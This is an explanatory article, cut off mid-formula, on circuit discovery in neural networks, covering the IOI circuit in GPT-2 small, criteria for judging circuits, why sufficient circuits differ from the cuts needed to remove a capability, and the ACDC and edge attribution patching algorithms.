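# Circuit discovery in neural networks and its value for interpretability and capability removal

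## What is a circuit, and what counts as finding one?

A circuit is a part of a neural network that carries out one particular behaviour, such as detecting curves in an image or choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Circuit discovery is the search for such parts, usually for the smallest part that can produce the behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. Nobody designs or labels these parts, because a network learns its behaviour from data during training. Researchers find them by switching off pieces of the network and observing how the output changes. Some hope that identifying the circuit behind a dangerous ability will make it easier to remove that ability from the model.

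The idea of a circuit took its present form in work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined individual neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier. One early layer contains neurons that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. These neurons get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors, and the strong positive weights linking a simple curve detector to a more sophisticated one form the shape of the curve. Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a "computational subgraph" of the network, made up of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. A feature here is a pattern of activity that stands for one recognisable property of the input.

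Language models have a different architecture, the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to decompose it, using toy models of at most two layers. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces a circuit of 26 components in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, at 117 million parameters, but researchers were still testing circuit methods on it in 2026. The nodes of the 2022 circuit are components of the architecture, which are coarser units than features, and most search algorithms since then have also used components.

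### The transformer as a graph

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total kept for each token position. Every layer reads the total, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which copies information from some token positions to others. An MLP layer is a small conventional neural network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the total at the final position to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of each kind and 12 heads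 in each attention layer, for a total of 144 heads.

For circuits, the important fact is that the residual stream is a plain sum. Let y₀ be its starting value and yⱼ the output of layer j. Then, as Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) write it in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, layer i computes

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + y₂ + … + yᵢ₋₁)

The output of layer 2 is one of the terms that layer 9 receives, just as it is for layer 3, and no layer in between has to pass it on. The graph of a transformer therefore has edges between distant layers as well as neighbouring ones. Elhage and colleagues describe "virtual weights" connecting any pair of layers. Multiplying the matrix with which one layer writes by the matrix with which a later layer reads gives the strength of their connection. The same applies to individual heads, because the output of an attention layer is the sum of its heads'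 outputs. The software that runs the model keeps only the running total and doesn't compute each edge separately, but both descriptions give the same output.

The number of edges depends on how finely one draws the graph. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) gave every head three separate inputs, two that determine where it attends and one that determines what it copies, which gave GPT-2 small 32,923 edges. In the simpler head-level graph of *Circuit Condensation* (2026), the same model has 2,041 edges, and the newer Qwen3-4B has 22 times as many. The number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes, which is why Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, searched over nodes instead of edges when they wanted to go down to single neurons.

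### A behaviour, a score and a pair of prompts

A circuit is always a circuit for a particular behaviour, so the search starts by choosing something the model does on a defined set of prompts. Wang and colleagues chose indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The task is still in use, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives practical reasons: the answer is a single token and so is easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, and results can be compared with earlier work.

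The standard score for IOI is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, and it gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 on a single prompt makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a component that predicts names in general, leaves the score unchanged.

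To find out which parts of the model produce the behaviour, researchers pair each clean prompt with a corrupted one, which lacks the information the behaviour depends on or calls for a different answer. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave an apple to". The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice, so the model has no basis for choosing between Alice and Bob.

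Activation patching uses such a pair of prompts to test one component at a time. Researchers run the model on the first prompt and save its activations, the values that its components compute. They then run it on the second prompt, replace one component's activation with the saved value, let the rest of the model run as usual, and measure the score. Repeating this for every component shows which ones affect the score.

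A map made by activation patching shows only the components that process what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that process the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence identifies those that process the language, and may miss those that recall the fact.

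The result also depends on which prompt supplies the saved values. Putting corrupted values into a clean run shows which components are necessary, because the behaviour breaks without them. Putting clean values into a corrupted run shows which are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can identify different components. Suppose the output depends on components A and B together. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If A or B alone is enough, restoring either one works, but corrupting only one does no visible harm, so someone who runs only the corrupting test will conclude that neither matters.

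### Switching off everything else

To run a circuit on its own, researchers ablate everything outside it, replacing the outputs of those parts with something uninformative. Zero ablation replaces them with zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later layers rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant, which zero ablation also removes. They used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Averaging over the three-name prompts keeps what those prompts have in common, such as the presence of a name at a certain position, but removes information about which name it is. Interchange ablation, also called resample ablation, uses the values from the corrupted partner of the current prompt, so it is activation patching applied to everything outside the circuit.

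Many later researchers prefer interchange ablation. Conmy and colleagues cite the argument that zeros and averages take the model too far from any state it reaches on real text, so its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works. Haider and colleagues add that pruning against zeros or averages may build a new solution from the remaining parts instead of finding the one the model uses. With interchange ablation, when the corrupted prompt has a different right answer, the substituted values pull the output towards that answer, and the circuit has to outweigh them.

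The same substitution works for a single edge. Removing the edge from j to i replaces yⱼ with its corrupted version in component i's sum, but components whose edges from j remain still receive the clean version.

Once a circuit runs alone, one can also compare its whole output with that of the full model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the full model gives token t the probability P(t) and the circuit gives it Q(t), then

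D(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t))

KL divergence is zero when the circuit and the full model give every token the same probability, and positive otherwise. Conmy and colleagues recommend it for automatic search because a search that maximises logit difference can overshoot. On IOI, they got circuits with logit differences above 15, several times the full model's, so the circuits did the task better than the model they were supposed to describe. Heimersheim and Nanda, writing about manual exploration of a model, trust logit difference most and point out that KL divergence also picks up a lot of variation unrelated to the task. The two recommendations are compatible, since overshooting is a danger mainly when a program is optimising the score.

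### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They looked first for heads that act directly on the logits, then for heads that act on those heads, and so on. To do this they used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a value only along chosen paths. They identified 26 heads in seven groups. A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position weight in what it copies.

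| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Mark the token after the first "John", for the induction heads to match |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the repetition of "John" by way of that mark |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
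| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are out of action |

The first five groups carry out a simple rule: find the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues tested the roles separately. To check that name movers copy names, they calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for which name occurs twice and one for where it first appears, and that the position signal matters more. Inverting the position signal alone lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so that the model favoured "John", while inverting the name signal alone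 lowered it only to 1.77.

Surprisingly, when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads that had contributed little before took over the copying. They suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Ablation therefore makes a component with a backup look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement by McGrath and colleagues in which backups compensated for about 70% of the loss, so the original component's effect was still visible but much smaller.

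Ablating negative heads improves the score, so a circuit that omits them looks better than it should. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model hedge, which would reduce the loss from confident mistakes in training. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) lists the ability to detect such components as an advantage of logit difference. This helps a researcher who inspects each head's score, but a search that keeps only the components that raise the score discards negative heads. Conmy and colleagues' IOI runs never recovered them when optimising logit difference.

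The 26 heads are only part of the computation. Wang and colleagues left all MLP layers switched on throughout. When they ablated every MLP layer after the first, the logit difference dropped to −1.1 and the model could no longer do the task. They found a circuit for moving information between positions, but did not explain what the MLP layers contribute.

### Faithful, complete, minimal

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit, and later work still uses their terms. F(C) is the average logit difference of circuit C when everything outside it is ablated, and F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model M.

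Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues measure it as |F(M) − F(C)|, the gap between the full model's score on the task and the circuit's. For the 26 heads the gap is 0.46, or 13% of the full model's score of 3.56, so the circuit retains 87% of the model's performance. A circuit that passes this test is sufficient for the behaviour.

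A faithful circuit may still leave out parts that the model uses. If a model has two identical subcircuits in parallel, either of which can do the task, one of them alone is perfectly faithful but omits the other. Completeness requires that the circuit C and the model M still perform alike after any subset K of the circuit is removed from both, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K. In this example, removing the known subcircuit leaves nothing of the circuit, while the model can still do the task with the other. The best-known circuit in a language model has 26 heads, too many to check every subset, so Wang and colleagues, who discovered it, tested a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search for damaging subsets found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete by their own test.

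Minimality guards against the opposite fault, superfluous parts. *Circuit Discovery*, a set of course notes by Yao and Prakash (2024), requires that for every node v in the circuit there be some set K of other nodes for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Each head must make a difference once certain others are removed. All 26 heads pass at a threshold of 1% of the original logit difference, but some barely do. For example, with the other name movers and the negative heads already removed, removing the backup head 9.0 (layer 9, head 0) lowers the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41.

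Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative heads and some of the heads that detect repetition. It scored better on faithfulness than the full 26-head circuit, with a gap of 0.1, but random knockouts showed much more easily that it was an incomplete account of what the model does.

### The formal problem

Search algorithms need a single target, and the usual formal statement keeps faithfulness and size and leaves completeness out. Among all circuits C in the model's graph, find

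C* = arg min |C| subject to |F(C) − F(M)| ≤ ε

where |C| is the number of edges and ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. Haider and colleagues state the problem in nearly this form, with the difference that their circuit may do better than the model but not worse by more than ε. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) likewise describes a search for a minimal subgraph that keeps performance within a margin. Bhaskar and colleagues turn the problem round: they fix how sparse the circuit must be and look for the most faithful one of that size. Both versions trade size against faithfulness, and no formula settles the right exchange rate. Heimersheim and Nanda consider 80% of the performance from 1% of the components more impressive than 90% from 10%.

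By this target, the 13-head circuit is better than the 26-head one because it is smaller and its score is closer to the model's. Even a perfect solution could therefore omit every backup head. This omission is a serious gap for someone who wants to stop the behaviour, though it matters little to someone who wants a short account of how the model normally does the task. A circuit that is sufficient for a behaviour may not be necessary for it, and GPT-2 small did the task almost as well after its name movers were removed.

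Each edge is either in the circuit or out of it, so a graph with E edges contains 2^E candidate circuits. A graph with 10 edges has 1,024, which a computer can test quickly. One of the small models that Conmy and colleagues studied, with two attention layers and no MLPs, has 305 edges and about 6.5 × 10⁹¹ candidates, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. For their graph of GPT-2 small, the number of candidates has 9,911 digits. Bhaskar and colleagues applied their method to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, so the number of candidates has more than a million digits.

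Practical methods therefore do not guarantee the smallest circuit. The word "minimal" tends to obscure this, because it describes a faithful circuit from which nothing can be dropped, even if a smaller faithful circuit exists. Suppose a signal can travel from input to output either through component A or through B and then C, and either route is enough. The route through A has two edges, and the route through B and C has three. A search that deletes A's route first ends with three edges and cannot delete any more, because cutting any of them would stop the signal.

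A circuit can pass an edge-by-edge check and still contain a smaller faithful circuit, because components can cancel each other. If one edge raises the logit difference by 2 and another lowers it by 2, dropping either one changes the score, but dropping both does not. The minimality criterion of Wang and colleagues is even looser. In the model with two parallel subcircuits, the two together satisfy it because each matters once the other is gone, even though dropping either one entirely would not lower the score. Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest set of components, and test only that the set is sufficient.

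### The workflow

Conmy and colleagues described a three-step procedure common to researchers' early work finding circuits by hand. The first step is to choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that brings it out, and a score. In one of their examples, the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The score is the probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones.

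The second step is to choose the nodes, which can be whole layers, attention heads or single neurons. Nodes can also be split by token position. Finer nodes allow a more precise explanation but require more computation. Conmy and colleagues did not separate positions when they studied a circuit that completes Python documentation, because doing so on long prompts would have made the runs much slower. As a result, they could not see that one head does different jobs at two positions, which earlier manual work had shown.

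The third step is to prune. Starting at the output, researchers patch the incoming edges, discard those that hardly affect the score, and move on to the components that the remaining edges come from. They often then repeat the process with different prompts or finer parts. Conmy and colleagues automated only this third step, with an algorithm called ACDC. Researchers still had to choose the prompts, score and parts, and explain what each surviving component does.

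## Why might better circuit discovery help both understanding and capability removal?

The argument that better search algorithms pay off twice rests on four premises:

1. A small part of the network carries each behaviour.
2. An algorithm can find that part.
3. A smaller and more exact circuit is easier to read.
4. Changing only that part removes the behaviour and spares the model's other abilities.

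Both uses depend on premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 adds the benefit for understanding, and premise 4 the benefit for removal.

Most interpretability researchers take for granted that a sparse subset of a network executes the algorithm behind its behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) lists this among the field's key assumptions. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, call it the circuit hypothesis and give it as the motivation for searching for circuits.

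### Who has argued for each half

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that circuits show the steps in a model's thinking. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits, but researchers had found only a few, by hand, so Anthropic was working to automate the search. The long-run goal is a "brain scan" that would diagnose problems such as a tendency to deceive, so that developers could treat them and scan again.

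*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by a researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of understanding networks completely through simpler, more faithful circuits. Its main argument is that someone who knows why a safety technique works can better judge whether it will keep working in future models. A commenter replied that no one could hold all the details of an AI system in mind, and that backup and negative heads make even a rough version of the goal hard to achieve in practice.

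For removal, *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2025) argues that knowing the mechanism behind a fact lets researchers edit the fact more robustly and with fewer side effects. To guide editing, it favours methods that identify a mechanism with predictable intermediate steps over methods that pick components mainly because they preserve the model's output.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) support the case for both understanding and capability removal, though they give more support to understanding. They expect a better account of how models implement knowledge to lead to new removal techniques and better tests of whether a removal has worked. But they suspect that interpretability's advantage lies in auditing and debugging, because most of machine learning already works on changing what models do, while interpretability is perhaps the only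 field that studies how they do it. They also warn that capabilities may belong to large, overlapping mechanisms, which would make any one of them hard to isolate.

Premise 3 is less secure than it looks. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) describe the preference for small circuits as a common convention in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. A short list of parts helps a reader only if a person can describe what each part does. Sharkey and colleagues point out that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things. Six heads like that could be harder to explain than twenty parts with one role each.

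### What each aim requires

A circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it, but researchers often write as if one set of parts could serve every purpose. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes the components of a circuit as "necessary and/or sufficient" for a behaviour, and the OpenAI researcher, in their post, asks for circuits that are both.

Adolfi and colleagues distinguish understanding from capability removal in a table that matches types of circuit to their uses. The smallest sufficient circuit gives the shortest description of a behaviour available within the model. Ablating any neuron in a minimal circuit breaks that circuit, but the full network may still produce the behaviour using its other parts. Removing the behaviour requires finding the neurons whose ablation breaks it in the full network. The table lists robustness separately, as the number of neurons,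 whichever they are, that the network can lose before the behaviour fails.

To understand a behaviour, a researcher needs a circuit that is sufficient to produce it and small enough to read. Removing the behaviour requires finding a set of parts whose loss stops it, that other abilities don't depend on, and that further training can't easily replace.

A search designed for removal looks quite different from the usual kind. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, worked with GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained a mask that chose which individual weights to delete, using a score with three goals:

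- On the target facts, such as "a cafe is a restaurant", the remaining model should come close to guessing at random.
- On other facts and on ordinary text, its predictions should stay as they were.
- The mask should delete as few weights as possible.

The score does not measure whether the deleted weights could produce the facts by themselves, which is the goal of searching for a sufficient circuit.

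In GPT-2 small, the mask deleted about 1.4% of the weights. Bayazit and colleagues measured the effect in perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the right word. On target facts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, perplexity started between 52 and 300 and rose by an average of 591. It rose by 0.5 on ordinary text and fell by 0.2 on other facts. Deleting the same share of weights at random raised perplexity on the target facts by only 24. When the mask had to delete whole neurons, perplexity rose by 716 on the target facts, but it also rose by 22 on other facts. This would be expected if single neurons serve several purposes, and it suggests that a search over coarse parts may fail to find a way to remove the target knowledge without damaging other knowledge, even where one exists.

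### Two paths and a shared part

The smallest circuit sufficient for a behaviour can have far fewer parts than must be cut to remove that behaviour. Suppose a model can produce a behaviour through either of two separate paths (an OR arrangement), each counted as one part. The smallest sufficient circuit is a single path. Deleting that path leaves the behaviour intact because the other still works, so removal must cut both. With ten interchangeable paths, the smallest circuit would still be one path, but removal would have to cut all ten. The name movers and backup heads in the IOI circuit are arranged roughly this way.

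If the behaviour needs both paths (AND), the smallest sufficient circuit contains both, but cutting either one removes the behaviour. Deleting the whole circuit would also work, but it would unnecessarily destroy the second path and anything else that path does.

The OR arrangement might also include a part S, which carries the result of either path to the output. If a harmless ability also depends on S, deleting S stops the unwanted behaviour but removes the harmless ability too. Deleting both A and B stops the unwanted behaviour and spares the harmless ability, though it takes two deletions instead of one.

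| Arrangement | Smallest sufficient circuit | Smallest cut | Smallest cut that spares the second ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | One path | Both paths | Both paths |
| A and B | Both paths | One path | One path |
| (A or B) and S, with S shared | S and one path | S | A and B |

If the unwanted behaviour depended only on S, a developer could not remove it cleanly by deleting components and would have to modify S instead.

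Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for such arrangements in GPT-2 small. They added a third type, ADDER, where each incoming edge contributes its own share of the result. By their analysis, the smallest set of edges with the best faithfulness consists of all AND and ADDER edges, plus one edge from each OR. The smallest set whose removal does the most damage consists of all OR and ADDER edges, plus one edge from each AND.

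Their experiments on the IOI task fit this account. Removing one edge of an AND changed the output about as much as removing two, while removing one edge of an OR changed it very little. The edges of an OR almost always came from components with the same function, which could stand in for each other, whereas those of an AND typically came from components with different functions. The same researchers later used this logic in *CLUE* (2025), a removal method that separates neurons to edit from neurons to keep and marks those where the two goals conflict.

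Most search algorithms corrupt parts of a clean run, which tends to miss parts that can substitute for one another. Chen and colleagues added the opposite test, restoring parts of a corrupted run, to three existing algorithms. On three tasks, with circuits of equal size from 100 to 5,000 edges, the new circuits were about as faithful as the old ones, but deleting them from the model damaged task performance noticeably more. Chen and colleagues call their contribution largely theoretical because faithfulness did not improve. But capability removal depends on that damage, and comparing faithfulness alone would have missed the improvement.

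### The rule that links circuits and cuts

One rule covers all these cases. Let G be the full set of parts, and let Φ(C) be true when the set C is sufficient for the behaviour. A set B is a cut if deleting it stops the behaviour, so that Φ(G∖B) is false. The rule assumes that adding parts never breaks a sufficient circuit:

if C ⊆ C′ and Φ(C) is true, then Φ(C′) is true

Hadad and colleagues call this property monotonicity. They prove that, where it holds, B is a cut if and only if it contains at least one part of every sufficient circuit.

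To prove this, first suppose that B contains no part of some sufficient circuit C. Then deleting B leaves all of C in place, possibly with other parts around it. By monotonicity, those other parts do no harm, so the behaviour survives. Now suppose that B contains at least one part of every sufficient circuit. The parts left after the deletion include nothing from B, so they cannot be a sufficient circuit, and the behaviour stops. Only the first case relies on monotonicity.

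Deleting the circuit an algorithm has found will therefore stop the behaviour only if every other sufficient circuit shares at least one part with it. Deletion fails in the plain OR example because A and B share no parts. In the example with the shared part, an algorithm might return A and S. Deleting them stops the behaviour only because the route through B also needs S, and losing S removes the harmless ability too. A circuit that is ideal for understanding a behaviour can thus be a poor guide to removing it, even when deleting the circuit stops the behaviour.

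A developer needs to list only the minimal sufficient circuits. Every sufficient circuit contains a minimal one, so a set that hits all the minimal circuits hits the rest too. Finding just one minimal circuit is not enough, so *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to recover all of them. Hadad and colleagues also prove that, under monotonicity, the smallest set that hits every cut is the smallest sufficient circuit. Knowing all the circuits would therefore give the cuts, and vice versa.

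Monotonicity can fail when parts cancel each other. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a small network that computes v₁ − v₂ + v₃, where each part passes on a positive input x. The full network and v₃ alone both output x, so v₃ is a sufficient circuit. Adding v₁ to that circuit changes its output to 2x, which no longer matches the full network. Deleting v₂ from the full network also gives 2x, even though v₃ is still there.

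A break of this kind does little to remove a capability. If the behaviour is to give a positive output for a positive input, a network that outputs 2x still does it. Deleting v₁ as well would restore the original output exactly. A developer should therefore define Φ by whether the model can still do the task rather than by how closely its output matches the original.

Hadad and colleagues show that monotonicity holds under a much stricter test of sufficiency. The circuit must match the model on every input in a range, whatever values the ablated parts take from a range at least as wide, including values from different inputs. Adding a part to the circuit then sets it to a value the test already allowed, so the larger circuit also passes. Ordinary ablation, which uses one replacement value for each part, doesn't guarantee this. Their experiments used image models with between 8 and 72 parts.

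The rule also applies only to a model whose weights don't change. Further training can build a path that did not exist during the search, so even a complete list of the circuits present then would not include it. A little training might be enough to restore a fact if the model still stores it and has lost only the part that passes it to the output. *Mechanistic Unlearning* therefore targets the components that look up a fact from its subject. Bayazit and colleagues fine-tuned their models after deletion, adjusting only a small number of parameters, and found that the models still struggled with questions that required the deleted knowledge.

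### Which improvements would serve which aim

Faster search would help with both. If a model contains millions of circuits, nobody can study many of them with a slow algorithm. For removal, speed would let a developer search after each deletion for a path that has taken over, and repeat this on many kinds of prompt. But some fast methods estimate the effect of each edge from gradients, and according to Chen and colleagues' analysis, the usual versions of these methods find none of the edges in an OR gate. Such a method could speed up the study of a model's normal route but miss the backups that a developer has to cut.

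Smaller circuits mainly help with understanding, as long as their parts are readable. For removal, a smaller sufficient circuit has no value in itself and may be worse, because the easiest way to shrink a circuit is to leave out alternative routes to the same behavior. A developer wants to limit damage to other abilities, and in the example with the shared part, the cut that removed more parts did less damage.

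Completeness matters most for removal, since one missed path can keep the behaviour going. It also has some value for understanding, because a reader who knows about the backup paths can predict what the model will do when its main path fails, although including them makes the account longer. An algorithm that labelled each path as the normal route or an alternative would serve both purposes. Chen and colleagues partly do this by separating OR edges from the rest.

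Specificity, the degree to which a set of parts serves only the target behaviour, also matters mainly for removal. An explanation can include parts that the model uses for many things, as long as it describes what they do in this case. Circuit searches usually score a circuit on one behaviour alone, so even the circuit with the best possible score could consist entirely of parts that the model also needs for abilities a developer wants to keep.

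## How do the main search algorithms work?

Circuit search algorithms all start from a computational graph, pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and a score for the behaviour. They differ in how they determine which edges matter. ACDC removes each edge in turn and measures the effect. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which is much faster but less accurate. Edge Pruning puts an adjustable gate on every edge and trains all the gates together. More recent methods combine these approaches, treat each position in a prompt separately, or train a second network to prune the edges.

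### ACDC

ACDC stands for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. Conmy and colleagues modelled it on the way researchers prune a network by hand. It first runs the model on the corrupted prompts and saves every activation. Then it starts with the full graph and moves from the output back towards the input. At each component, it takes the incoming edges one at a time:

1. Replace the value that the edge carries with the saved corrupted value.
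2. Run the model on the clean prompts and measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the output of the graph that remains.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.

With G for the full graph and H for the graph that remains, ACDC removes the edge from w to v if

D(G‖H∖{w→v}) − D(G‖H) < τ

Suppose a tiny model has one component, A, which reads the input and writes to the output. The input also has a direct edge to the output, so the graph has three edges. With a threshold of 0.1 and invented divergences, the search goes like this:

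| Edge tested | Divergence before | Divergence after | Rise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → output | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Keep |
| Input → output | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 | Remove |
| Input → A | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.94 | Keep |

The surviving circuit runs from the input through A to the output, with a final divergence of 0.06. The threshold limits the increase from each removal but not the total, so small increases can add up. If removing ten unimportant edges added 0.06 each, every removal would be allowed, but the final divergence would be 0.6, six times the threshold.

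The order in which ACDC tests edges can also change the circuit it finds. If the direct edge and the route through A could each produce the behaviour alone, ACDC would remove whichever it tested first and keep the other. By default, ACDC tests inputs from later layers before those from earlier ones. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected their results on one task, induction, in which a model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt.

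ACDC's best-known result is on the Greater-Than task, where GPT-2 small completes a range of years with a later year. It kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found. Those edges covered all five types of component in the manual circuit. So the search can discard nearly all the irrelevant edges, at least on a simple task. The agreement is weaker evidence that the circuit is complete, since Conmy and colleagues warn that circuits found by hand probably include unnecessary edges and miss some important ones.

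ACDC's results depended heavily on its settings. Conmy and colleagues compared its circuits with the manual ones over a range of thresholds, using a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.5 is about chance. On Greater-Than, ACDC reached 0.85 with KL divergence but only 0.46 with the task's own metric. On IOI, it reached 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with logit difference. The choice of metric made almost no difference on a task about completing Python documentation.

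ACDC's results also depended on the replacement values. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a network, so that researchers know the right circuit in advance. ACDC did poorly on both with corrupted values, but with zeros it recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold. Researchers studying an unfamiliar behaviour have no known circuit to check against, so they can't easily tell which settings to trust.

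ACDC never recovered the negative heads in the IOI circuit when it used logit difference. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds, which also kept many other edges.

ACDC spends most of its computation on forward passes (runs of the model from input to output), because each edge it tests needs a new one. It can skip edges into components that have already lost all their outgoing edges, but Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, still counted between 3,401 and 19,940 passes per behaviour in GPT-2 small. When Bhaskar and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI with 200 pairs of prompts, it took more than five hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. Doubling the number of prompts roughly doubled the time. In larger models, each pass is slower and there are many more edges to test.

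### Edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these thousands of tests with one calculation. It uses gradients, which measure how fast the score changes when an internal value changes slightly. A single backward pass, the same procedure used to train networks, starts from the score and works back through the network to compute the gradients for every component.

For an edge from component u to component v, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of corrupting the edge as

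score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

Here zᵤ is the output of u on the clean prompt, z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and L is the score for the behaviour. The gradient comes from the clean run. If corrupting the edge would lower its value by 2, and L rises by 0.3 for each unit of that value, the estimated effect on L is −0.6. In a real model the edge carries a list of numbers, so EAP multiplies each number's change by its gradient and adds up the results.

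The calculation needs two forward passes, one on each prompt, and one backward pass on the clean prompt. A single backward pass is enough because all the edges into v share one gradient. The input of v is a plain sum, so a small change has the same effect on v whichever edge it arrives through. Syed and colleagues averaged the absolute value of each edge's score over many pairs of prompts and kept the k edges with the highest averages. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies the same formula to whole components in a single line of code.

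EAP took 21 seconds on the 200 pairs of prompts that had taken ACDC more than five hours. But it cannot use KL divergence, the score that works best for ACDC. EAP takes its gradient from a clean run with nothing ablated, where the divergence from the full model is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is zero for every edge. Syed and colleagues therefore used each task's own score, such as logit difference.

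The estimates can be far from the true effects. When Syed and colleagues patched each edge on the Python documentation task, they found that the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large on average. EAP's circuits still matched the manual ones better than ACDC's did on IOI and Greater-Than, though ACDC with KL divergence did better on the documentation task. A method that keeps the top k edges can work despite large errors in the scores, as long as the right edges rank near the top. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept improved the results further, and Syed and colleagues recommend using the two in that order.

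### When the gradient is flat

EAP can give an important edge a score of zero. Suppose the score for the behaviour depends on an edge's value a through

f(a) = min(a, 1)

Suppose the score rises with an edge's value a until a reaches 1, then stays flat, which is called saturation. If a is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, corrupting the edge lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the true effect has size 1. But the gradient at a = 2 is 0, so EAP estimates the effect as 2 × 0 = 0 and ranks the edge at the bottom, even though it controls the whole output.

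EAP can also overestimate a change. If the clean value is 0.5 and the corrupted value is 2.5, the score rises by only 0.5, from 0.5 to 1. The gradient at 0.5 is 1, so EAP's estimate is 2 × 1 = 2, four times the actual change. Syed and colleagues found that the largest overestimates in their experiment came from curves that flatten in this way.

Averaging the gradient along the path between the two values solves the problem in both cases. In the first example, the gradient is 1 from 0 to 1 and 0 from 1 to 2, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the true effect. This always works for a single value, because the average gradient times the distance is the total change. The technique is called integrated gradients, and it was already used to measure how much each part of an input contributes to a network's output.

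Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined it with EAP to make EAP-IG. The score becomes

score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂(input of v)

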